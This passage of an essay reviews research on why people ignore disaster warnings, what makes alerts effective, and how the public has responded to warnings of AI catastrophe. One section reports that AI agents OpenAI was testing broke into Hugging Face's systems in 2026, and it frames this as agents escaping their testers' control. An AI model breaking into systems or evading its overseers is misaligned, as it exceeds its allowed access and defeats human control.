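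Some errors, however, were recorded before the outcome was known, such as the mortgage managers' house purchases and the last radio call by Armero's mayor, so hindsight did not create them. But hindsight makes it easy to group them under one name, even though they had little in common beyond being wrong. The managers relied on years of rising prices, while the mayor expected the mud to move slowly.

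Yamori also thinks the concept has encouraged authorities to rely too heavily on information. He would rather people worked out together what a disaster means for them. Katada took a broadly similar approach in his lessons in Kamaishi.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Lindell told Ripley that most people never experience a disaster, so disbelief is "the most reasonable reaction when something bad happens". His argument also applies to warnings, since most warnings are not followed by harm to the people who receive them. Even when a tornado does follow a warning, it misses most of the houses in the warned area.

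Whether to act depends on more than whether the warning will probably come true. Let p be the chance that the danger reaches a household, L the harm that acting would prevent if it did, and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if

**p × L > C**

Suppose it costs a couple $1,000 to evacuate before a hurricane. If the surge reaches their house while they are in it, each has a 2% chance of dying. If a life is valued at $10 million, leaving would prevent an expected loss of 2 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $400,000, if the surge came. They should therefore leave if the chance of the surge reaching them is above 1 in 400.

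| The couple's situation | p | L | Expected benefit of leaving | Worth $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House near the shore | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| House on a hill | 0.1% | $400,000 | $400 | No |
| House near the shore, but they expect only a miserable night upstairs | 10% | $5,000 | $500 | No, on their own estimate |

The couple on the hill are right to ignore the warning. A neighbour near the shore who always predicts that the water won't come will be right nine times out of ten and should still leave. So the high rate of false alarms justifies a lot of doubt, but often doesn't justify staying.

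The couple who expect a miserable night have the probability right and reason sensibly from it, but they misjudge what the water would do. Many people in the Ahr valley seem to have made the same mistake. Warning the couple that the water would reach the upper floor might help, but repeating the 10% probability would not.

For some people, evacuating is itself dangerous. If moving a frail care home resident carries a 1% chance of killing them, and staying through a flood carries a 20% chance, then moving them is safer only if the chance of a flood is above 5%. Waiting for a better forecast can also be sensible if there will still be time to pack and drive.

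### The eight disasters compared

The four explanations for a weak response often occur together. The table gives a judgement of how much each contributed.

| Disaster | Discounted danger | Missing information | No means to act | Official reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center | Small: few people kept working | Large: many could not find out what had happened | Large: no stairs above floor 91 of the north tower | Large in the south tower |
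| Hurricane Katrina | Medium: memories of Camille | Medium: some never heard the order | Large: no car, illness | Small: the order to leave was late |
| Levees (Stockton) | Unclear | Large: most had heard nothing about the risk | Small | Large: maps put the area outside the floodplain |
| Tsunami (Kamaishi) | Medium: recent waves were small | Large: corrections came too late | Small | Large: low forecast, drills in an unsafe building |
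| Ahr valley flood | Medium: some refused to leave | Large: few expected danger to life | Medium: people who needed help to move | Medium: the state denied an extreme threat |
| Armero eruption | Medium: some expected only ash or a flood | Large: no general alarm | Small: high ground was near | Large: calming messages that evening |
| Banking crises | Large: mortgage managers bought houses | Medium: data came from calm years | Medium: rivals undercut cautious lenders | Small |
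| COVID-19 (Britain) | Medium: confidence in February | Large: few tests | Large: no mass testing or tracing | Medium: misleading assurances to ministers |

Normalcy bias is most useful for describing the mortgage boom, when well-paid professionals had plenty of information and still bet their own money on rising prices. It also fits people who stayed during Katrina in houses that Camille had spared, and people in the Ahr valley who would not leave while standing in water. But even in these cases, the term barely explains why people were confident. Saying that residents judged Katrina by Camille is a better explanation because it suggests what a forecaster should have told them.

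The term is least useful where people were acting on what officials had told them. Saying that the L'Aquila families who stayed indoors had normalcy bias leaves out the official's reassurance and the precaution it reportedly persuaded them to give up. Applied to Stockton and Kamaishi, the term would similarly leave out that the Stockton residents trusted a federal map and that the people in Kamaishi went where they had practised going.

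The term "normalcy bias" can also hide a lack of useful information. Bushfire CRC, an Australian research centre, examined interviews with survivors of the February 2009 bushfires, which killed 173 people. The first of its ten lessons was that people make worse decisions about survival when they lack accurate, timely and specific information about the threat to them personally.

The comparison probably understates how many people discounted the danger, because much of the evidence comes from survivors, who may prefer to say that nobody warned them. The categories also overlap, since official reassurance works by persuading people to discount the danger. The remedies differ, however, because officials can correct false confidence that they caused without changing human psychology.

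### Bias and the truth of a warning

People sometimes cite normalcy bias to support a warning. The Effective Altruism Forum page *Normalcy bias* lists it among the biases that affect how people judge the risk of human extinction, and defines it as a refusal to plan for, or react to, a disaster that has never happened before.

That description fits people who ignore a false warning just as well. It would fit anyone in Sulmona who dismissed Giuliani's prediction of an earthquake, which never happened. People can also reject a true warning for a bad reason or accept a false one for a good reason, so finding a bias in the doubters does not settle whether they are wrong. Whatever the politicians' reasons for complaining about the 1985 hazard map, it deserved attention because a mudflow from Ruiz had crossed the site of Armero in 1845.

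## What gets people to act on a warning

A household may fail to act because it never gets the warning, doesn't believe it, thinks it is meant for someone else, doesn't know what to do, or can't do it. These failures need different remedies, but researchers have run many experiments on the wording of messages and very few on practical help such as transport.

### Getting the warning to people

The best field evidence comes from Bihar, a flood-prone state in India. Google sends flood alerts to Android phones there, but in a 2019 survey of 81 villages only about one respondent in five used a smartphone. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* describes a trial in 319 panchayats, local governments that each cover two to five villages. All had the phone alerts, and in some, chosen at random, trained volunteers also passed the alerts on. The trial's registration,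 Jagnani and Pande's *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (2021), says the volunteers' methods included loudspeakers, door-to-door visits, phone calls and text messages.

IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) reports early results. In the 2023 flood season, households with volunteers received an average of 3.5 more alerts than comparison households, which received about 0.7. The households with volunteers were 83% more likely to get an alert before the water reached their area and 91% more likely to say they trusted the alerts completely.

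They also spent 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, which IDinsight gives as falls of 35.5% and 8.9%. Both percentages imply a base of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably shares of total medical spending, which would have fallen by about 44%. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme saves households $12 to $36 in medical costs in a severe flood season.

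The volunteers also did outreach work during the floods, so the savings may not come from the warnings alone. And people in Bihar know floods well. Jagnani and Pande's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* quotes Jogender Yadav, a villager who had received no warning in 2022, as saying, "The river herself tells us when she is coming."

### Getting people to believe it

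Mileti and Peek advise officials to repeat a warning often, keep it consistent, and issue it jointly with scientists and well-known organisations, because people disagree about whom to trust. A phone alert has little room to name several sources. In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (2014), Bean, Liu and colleagues looked for the best single source as part of eight experiments in which about 2,200 people read invented alerts, but none was clearly best. In discussions of an alert about radioactive material, some people in Denver trusted the local police because they knew them, while one asked what the police would know about radiation.

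Disbelief may be a smaller problem than it seems. Bean and colleagues surveyed people who had received phone alerts during a severe flood in Boulder, Colorado, in 2013. On average, respondents rated the messages' believability between 5.4 and 5.6 out of 6, depending on the source.

People increasingly get warnings from AI systems as well as from officials. In two online experiments with 599 residents of China, *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* found that people trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When the two agreed, people had more trust and a stronger intention to act, but the experiments did not measure whether people acted.

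Forecasters can also acknowledge that the danger may not come by stating its probability. In the icy-roads experiment described earlier, this improved decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Fields (2025) compared probabilistic and traditional tornado warnings by showing 347 people three simulated warnings each, but measured only what they intended to do. According to Mileti and Peek, people interpret the same probability differently, with some hearing a 50% chance as near certainty and others as fairly unlikely. For an unprecedented event, forecasters may have no reliable probability to give.

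### Making the danger personal

More than a quarter of the people who received the Boulder alert did not think it was meant for them. Some were probably right, because the system could not target small areas and the message described the location only as "in this area".

A map can help if it marks the reader's own location. Bean and colleagues tested this with 202 people, measuring how much they saw the danger as personal. With a map that showed both the danger area and the reader's location, 64% scored above the median, compared with 48% with no map. A map of the danger area alone did no better than no map, at 43%.

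Many weather services have begun to issue impact-based warnings, which describe what the weather will do as well as its strength. "Winds of 120 km/h" becomes "winds strong enough to bring down trees and cut power". The results are mixed:

- In a 2015 survey about an imaginary windstorm, *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* found that such warnings increased people's concern and sense of threat, but not their intention to act.
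- In a Swiss online experiment, also with an imaginary event, people who read impact-based warnings were more likely to choose to protect themselves.
- *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment that randomly assigned people to one kind of warning or the other before real weather. Impact-based warnings changed behaviour no more than standard ones did. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event.

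The field experiment deserves the most weight because it measured responses to real weather. But most people already know what a strong wind does, so a description of the impacts might have helped more in the Ahr valley, where people misjudged what the flood would do to them. People responded more strongly to late warnings, which the paper attributes to fear of an imminent threat. They may also have reasoned that a forecast for this afternoon is more reliable than one for the day after tomorrow.

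### Telling people what to do

Mileti and Sorensen's research on warnings identified five things that a message should contain. Mileti and Peek explain them with examples from a nuclear accident:

- **Source.** Who is speaking, and which experts have they consulted?
- **Hazard.** What is happening, and how could it hurt people? If they know that the danger is in the air, they will understand why they should close their car windows.
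- **Location.** Which streets are in danger, and which are safe? Without the second part, people who are safe may leave and block the roads.
- **Time.** When will the danger arrive, and by when should people have acted?
- **Action.** What exactly should people do? To some people, "evacuate" may mean going out to the front yard.

Bean and colleagues tested which of these matter most by giving 468 people a long alert with all five elements or with one missing. When the alert left out advice on what to do, the share of people who scored above the median on understanding how to protect themselves fell from 52% to 17%, and the share strongly inclined to look for more information before acting rose from 46% to 66%. When it left out the description of the hazard, the share who saw the danger as personal fell from 50% to 33%. Removing the source or the time did no clear harm.

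Another experiment compared alerts of different lengths. In a laboratory, 155 people each read one alert about a radiological hazard.

| Alert | Understood it well | Saw the danger as personal | Would look for more information first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Reordered, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

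The percentages are again the shares who scored above the median. Compared with the standard alert, the longest one had standardised effects of 0.42 on understanding, 0.25 on seeing the danger as personal and −0.35 on the inclination to search, where 0 means no effect. All three were statistically significant, although each group had only about 40 people. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) also conclude in *Milling and Public Warnings* that longer messages reduce milling. The researchers asked people what they would do, so the time saved in a real emergency is unknown. In the Newcastle underground experiment, detailed announcements got passengers moving much sooner than a brief one, which suggests that the effect is real.

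Emergency managers in the Denver focus groups still preferred 140 characters, because they thought the public would not read more. In 2019 the United States raised the limit from 90 to 360 characters (Doermann, 2019, *Development of a Research-Based Short Message Creation Tool for Wildfire Emergencies*). Officials have not made full use of the space. FEMA analysed real alerts sent up to April 2022 and judged 21% of the 360-character messages complete, compared with 3% of the shorter ones. Only 19% of the longer messages included how much time people had to act.

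A vague alert may even reassure people. De Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2025), in *Underestimating terrorism threat*, argue that readers who cannot tell where an attack might happen or what to do about it make optimistic assumptions about the missing details. They reviewed theory and did not test this claim.

The table shows an alert in the old American format, rewritten for the hypothetical household by the river that had 90 minutes to escape a flood.

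| Element | Vague alert | Better alert |
|---|---|---|
| Source | NWS | Hart County Sheriff and National Weather Service: |
| Hazard | Flash Flood Warning | The river will flood houses up to 6 feet deep. |
| Location | this area | In danger: Mill Rd, River St, Low Ln. Streets above the railway are safe. |
| Time | til 5:00 AM | Water arrives about 3:10 AM. Leave by 2:30 AM. |
| Action | Avoid flood areas. Check local media. | Go up Hill Rd to Central School, on foot if you have no car. If you can't leave, get to an upper floor and call 911. |

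The new alert has about 330 characters, so it fits within the current limit. The old one gives the time when the warning expires, but a family can't work out from that when the water will come. People who get the old alert also have to look for more information, and the household spent 22 minutes finding its street on a map and working out what to do and where to go. If the new alert had saved those 22 minutes and the drive had taken just as long, the family would have arrived at 2:58, 12 minutes before the water reached its street.

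Officials can write such an alert only if they know where the water will go, and in the Ahr valley they did not. In such cases, Mileti and Peek advise officials to be definite about the uncertainty. For example, an official can say that nobody knows whether a reactor will explode, and that everyone within two miles should leave now because it might.

### Frightening people

A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm people will suffer if they ignore its advice. Researchers usually report its effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.3, a randomly chosen person who saw the message has about a 58% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

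Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect size of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, which is encouraging for evacuation.

Warnings also work better when they assure people that the advice works (response efficacy). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons and found an effect of 0.35 with this assurance and 0.18 without it. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference. Bigsby and Albarracín also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000), in which statements of response efficacy had an effect of 0.34 on intentions and 0.26 on behaviour.

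Witte and Allen warned that strong fear without a convincing remedy makes people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Both could be right, because a message can make some people defensive and still persuade a larger number.

Warnings usually change people's intentions more than their behaviour. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found the largest effects when a message raised people's sense of risk, their belief in the remedy and their confidence in themselves together. The effect was 0.98 on intentions but 0.45 on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal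 did not increase the number of people who got a tetanus vaccine.

These results apply only loosely to disasters. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health, and half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. In the Boulder survey, people who found the alert more frightening did not avoid flood areas any sooner.

### Helping people who cannot leave

Rewording a warning will not help people who cannot leave because they have no car. Studies disagree about which other households will be slow to leave. *Review of evacuee mobilization challenges causing time-lag* (Li, Maghelal and colleagues, 2022) covers research on the time between deciding to leave and leaving. One study in the review found that income, household size and home ownership affected this delay, while another found that social characteristics had no effect.

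The evidence for shelters is strong, although it does not come from trials. After a cyclone killed about 138,000 people in Bangladesh in 1991, Caryn Bern and colleagues (1993) surveyed 1,123 people from the affected area. Of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building, 22% died, while everyone who took refuge in one survived. The researchers did not choose the households at random, and people who reached a solid building may have been fitter or lived closer to one, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

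There is less evidence on transport. Before Hurricane Gustav in 2008, New Orleans moved roughly 18,000 people out by bus, train and plane, which it had not done for Katrina. Many of them probably had no other way to leave. But memories of Katrina were fresh, and there is no similar city to compare with, so nobody can say how many people the transport saved.

The Bihar trial combined door-to-door visits with loudspeakers and phone calls, so its results can't isolate the effect of the visits. Money might also help people leave, but *Fast Action for Floods*, by Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, is mainly about recovery. Its trial in Bangladesh and Nepal compares cash given within days of a flood with the same amount given months later.

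### Preparing years ahead

Homeowners can easily put off buying flood insurance because they have plenty of time to decide. Information campaigns on protective measures for homeowners have had positive but somewhat limited effects, according to *Empathy in Environmental Risk Communication* (2026).

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther propose a "behavioral risk audit", in which planners start with six biases: short-sightedness, forgetting, optimism, inertia, simplification and copying others. They work out how each bias would affect people's decisions about the risk, then design a remedy. Planners usually start with the hazard instead and then tell people about it. If homeowners balk at the upfront cost of raising a house, for example, a long-term loan would spread the cost. The evidence concerns particular remedies rather than the audit as a whole.

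**Defaults** address inertia. In the early 1990s, drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between car insurance with a full right to sue and a cheaper policy with a limited right. The default was the cheaper policy in New Jersey and the more expensive one in Pennsylvania. Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) reported that about 20% of New Jersey drivers chose the full right to sue, compared with about 75% in Pennsylvania. Defaults might also work for flood insurance, which people tend to let lapse. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues (2012) found that the typical American flood policy lasted only two to four years.

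**Subsidies** lead more people to buy insurance, but often too few. Shawn Cole and colleagues (2013) varied the price of rainfall insurance in randomised experiments in rural India. Lower prices increased sales, but the researchers concluded that most households would still not buy at prices typical of American insurance, partly because they lacked cash or did not trust the product. The United States began subsidising flood insurance in 1968, but few households had bought it when Tropical Storm Agnes caused severe floods in 1972. Congress required it for many mortgages the next year.

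**Reframing** presents a 1% chance each year as a 26% chance over 30 years. Carmen Keller and colleagues (2006) found that people saw more danger in a flood risk when it was described over 30 years instead of one. Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther (2020) ran six experiments with real money at stake. Participants bought more insurance when they saw the risk over the longer period, and the effect lasted when they made repeated decisions and saw the results. Describing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened may have a similar effect, though perhaps only by removing false comfort.

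### Which remedies have the best evidence

This ranking puts measured behaviour ahead of intentions, and disasters ahead of other subjects. The order in the middle is debatable.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Tested on an event unlike any that people had known? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Volunteers who pass on alerts | Randomised field trial in Bihar | No |
| 2. Specific instructions | Underground evacuations; alert experiments that measured intentions | Partly: invented radiological alerts |
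| 3. Solid shelters | Survey of deaths in the 1991 cyclone | No |
| 4. Defaults | Car insurance in two states | No |
| 5. Subsidies | Randomised trials of rainfall insurance, with modest sales | No |
| 6. Describing a risk over decades | Experiments with real money | No |
| 7. Frightening messages with response efficacy | Many experiments, mostly on health and intentions | No |
| 8. School lessons and drills | Kamaishi in 2011, with no close comparison | Yes |
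| 9. Transport | Hurricane Gustav, with no comparison | No |
| 10. Impact-based warnings | Field experiment that found no gain in behaviour | No |

Of the remedies in the table, only Katada's lessons in Kamaishi were tested by a real disaster larger than any the people involved had experienced. Whether the other results apply to such disasters depends on how similarly people respond to different hazards. Mileti and Peek think the same principles govern how people respond to floods, earthquakes and toxic chemicals.

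Bean and colleagues' experiments support this for long messages but not for short ones. They compared alerts about a tsunami, a gunman in a shopping mall and a radiological hazard. With 90-character alerts, 51% of readers scored above the median on understanding the tsunami message, but only 28% did for the radiological one. With 1,380 characters, the figures were 74% and 62%, and the difference was not statistically significant. People can use what they already know about tsunamis to fill the gaps in a short message, but few know what to do about a radioactive cloud.

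## How the public has responded to warnings of AI catastrophe

Warnings of AI catastrophe are far less specific than an alert about a radioactive cloud. They are usually about human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, and the people who give them cannot tell a household when the catastrophe might happen, where it would start or what to do.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost all mental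 work) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, but the heads of those three companies did not.

Some of the most widely reported warnings of 2026 came from people who had worked at AI companies. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Sputnik News (2026), a Russian state outlet, attributes an estimate of 10% to two Anthropic employees.

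Nobody knows whether the warnings about AI are right. In the earlier cases the disaster happened, so it made sense to ask who had underestimated it. A weak response to the AI warnings may turn out to be a terrible mistake, or it may be like ignoring the earthquake predicted for Sulmona, which never came.

### How many people are worried

Pollsters get very different answers depending on how they ask. SmarterArticles reports a YouGov survey for Yahoo News, and Sputnik News reports in detail on a Public First survey for Politico. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of adults in general.

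| Survey of Americans | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
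| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

The gap between 53% and 27% is very wide for such similar questions, even allowing that registered voters differ from adults in general and that "destroy humanity" may suggest something short of killing everyone. Headlines can widen the gap further. For example, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) seems to have reached its figure by adding Public First's 17% and 46%, which counts people who called the risk moderate as fearing it.

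In an older YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 62% for an act of God. A quarter said the same of an alien invasion. Some respondents must therefore have counted very small chances as "somewhat likely" or not answered seriously. A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an earlier YouGov poll, thought the wording of the question about concern probably biased the results.

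Trends are more reliable because the question wording stays the same. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The jump in 2023 could reflect the arrival of ChatGPT, that year's warnings or both. In June 2026, after three more years of warnings, the figure was again 52%. Although the total was the same in 2023 and 2026, this share rose from 42% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

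### Belief, relevance and responsibility

The first step in the Protective Action Decision Model is receiving the warning. Polls measure this poorly, because asking people about extinction from AI also tells them about it. Belief in the risk looks fairly widespread, since only 7% of Public First's respondents denied that there was any.

Unemployment is the danger that people connect with their own lives. McClain and Park found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Axios notes that research suggests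 fewer jobs have been lost than this implies, so in this case many people may be overestimating a new danger.

Fewer Americans worry about extinction than about more immediate harms. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% for misinformation and 83% for privacy. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

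Most Americans want the government to act and do not trust AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, and 86% supported compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In a Public First poll, 48% supported a pause on more advanced systems, while 31% preferred to continue.

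These preferences depend on the alternatives offered. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. 63% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban.

As with earthquakes, people who hold the government responsible for dealing with a danger may do little about it themselves.

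### Votes, protests and donations

In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The magazine reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. This implies that about 2% thought extinction likely and named AI, and that about 4% named AI without expecting extinction.

| | Share of voters | Ranked AI in their top two | Rate within the group |
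|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction from AI likely | 27% | 2% of all voters | About 7% |
| Did not | 73% | 4% of all voters | About 5% |

Rounding could account for the whole difference between 7% and 5%. Expecting AI to end humanity therefore had little or no connection with making AI a political priority, and most voters who did prioritize it must have had other reasons.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 showed much the same. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose post-election poll ranked AI last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten the state of democracy. More people name AI when they can choose many issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead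 Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an October survey in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. Only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed that spring for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) had expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

Yet people voted against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, when local ballots gave them the chance. Mills reports that opponents won 40 of 41 local contests, and that areas that restricted data centres differed little by party. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, some called the buildings "soulless" or feared surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought wider anxiety about AI also played a part, but these votes are not good evidence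 of concern about extinction.

They are better evidence of what turns unease into action. A proposed data centre has an address and a decision date, and voters can act against it in a few minutes. Tamilla Triantoro, who worked on the Quinnipiac survey, said that AI faces a test of acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

Protests specifically about catastrophic risk have been much smaller. In June 2025 dozens of people joined a demonstration by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office. A few activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices that September. Donations are a poor guide to public feeling, because most of the money for work on catastrophic risk has come from a handful of wealthy donors.

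A similar gap between belief and action exists for climate change. According to the forum discussion, more than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet green parties in Europe had seen no huge surge in support. Some respondents may have been expressing general gloom. But a voter who sincerely fears extinction from AI may still sensibly choose between two candidates on the cost of living if both have the same AI policy, or none.

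### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed opinion

Lakshya Jain, political data director at The Argument, argued that public opinion can change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. He compared AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. In July 2026, after he made this argument, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

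Opinion does not seem to have changed that way after the break-in. In late September, after both the incident and the researchers' warnings, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. This is the best comparison available because Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after, but it is an imperfect test. A person could become much more worried about human survival without expecting more harm from a chatbot at work.

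YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same incidents, so politics or the news they follow probably explains much of the difference.

Nobody was hurt in the break-in, so people could interpret it the way they interpret a near miss from a hurricane. They might conclude that AI agents can already escape their testers' control, or that the agents escaped and no disaster followed.

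### Experiments on extinction warnings

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, then measured their concerns.

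The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The researchers had registered their plans in advance and had a large sample, so this is strong evidence that such headlines do not distract ordinary readers from present harms, at least right after they read one.

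The distraction argument is more plausible for people with a fixed budget of time or money. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction cannot use the same afternoon for a hearing on biased hiring software, and a survey experiment cannot rule out such a trade-off. The experiment also did not test whether worried readers act on their worry. They may not, because fear appeals work better with a convincing remedy, and most warnings of extinction recommend nothing that an ordinary reader can do.

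### The smoke-filled room

One explanation for inaction is that people take their cue from one another. Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) tested this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then sent smoke in through a wall vent. They stopped the experiment if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes, by which time the room was hard to see across.

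| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one person would have done so in almost every group:

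**1 − (1 − 0.75)³ = 98%**

Students who stayed put told the researchers they had decided the smoke did not come from a fire. They suggested steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Each seems to have seen the others sitting calmly and concluded that nothing was wrong.

The groups were small, and one more report among the students who sat with actors would have doubled their reporting rate. A later meta-analysis of bystander studies by Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) supports the general effect, but the presence of others reduced helping less in dangerous emergencies, possibly because these are easier to recognise. The evidence about AI is ambiguous, like thin smoke from a vent, so the experiment is probably more relevant to AI than to a building visibly on fire.

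### "No fire alarm"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, built on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for walking out. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, but a person who reacts to smoke alone risks embarrassment.

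Yudkowsky argues that no event will do this for AGI before it exists. Experts can misjudge how close a technology is even when they are building it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. Researchers will also know how badly their current systems work and will keep finding reasons to think AGI is distant. Yudkowsky claims that people who wait for an undeniable sign before acting will still be waiting when AGI arrives. He does not claim that this shows AGI is near.

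Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that the fire alarm metaphor makes alarms sound too decisive and embarrassment too important. People often ignore real fire alarms. The students in the smoke-filled room may have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless, in which case they were mistaken but not embarrassed. Groups also act on many dangers that have no alarm, as evidence builds up and respected people speak openly about their fears.

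Evidence from evacuations supports Grace's view of how alarms work. In the Newcastle underground experiment, detailed announcements got people moving far sooner than an alarm bell, and in Kamaishi the younger pupils left in response to a social cue rather than an official alarm. Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that no single event will settle the matter, has held up better. The 2023 statement made it much more respectable to discuss extinction, and the 2026 break-in was a concrete incident, but neither produced general agreement about what to do.

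Embarrassment is also a weak explanation for how the public behaves now. Majorities have repeatedly said in published polls that they are worried, so worried people need not think they are alone. Embarrassment may have mattered more in 2017 among AI researchers, whom Yudkowsky mostly had in mind.

### The case that the public is right to stay calm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Better AI methods do not change much until companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around them, and safety rules slow this down further where mistakes could cause serious harm. That leaves time to notice and correct problems. They also distinguish an AI system's intelligence from the power people give it, and think that ordinary safeguards, such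 as limiting its access and monitoring it, can keep people in control.

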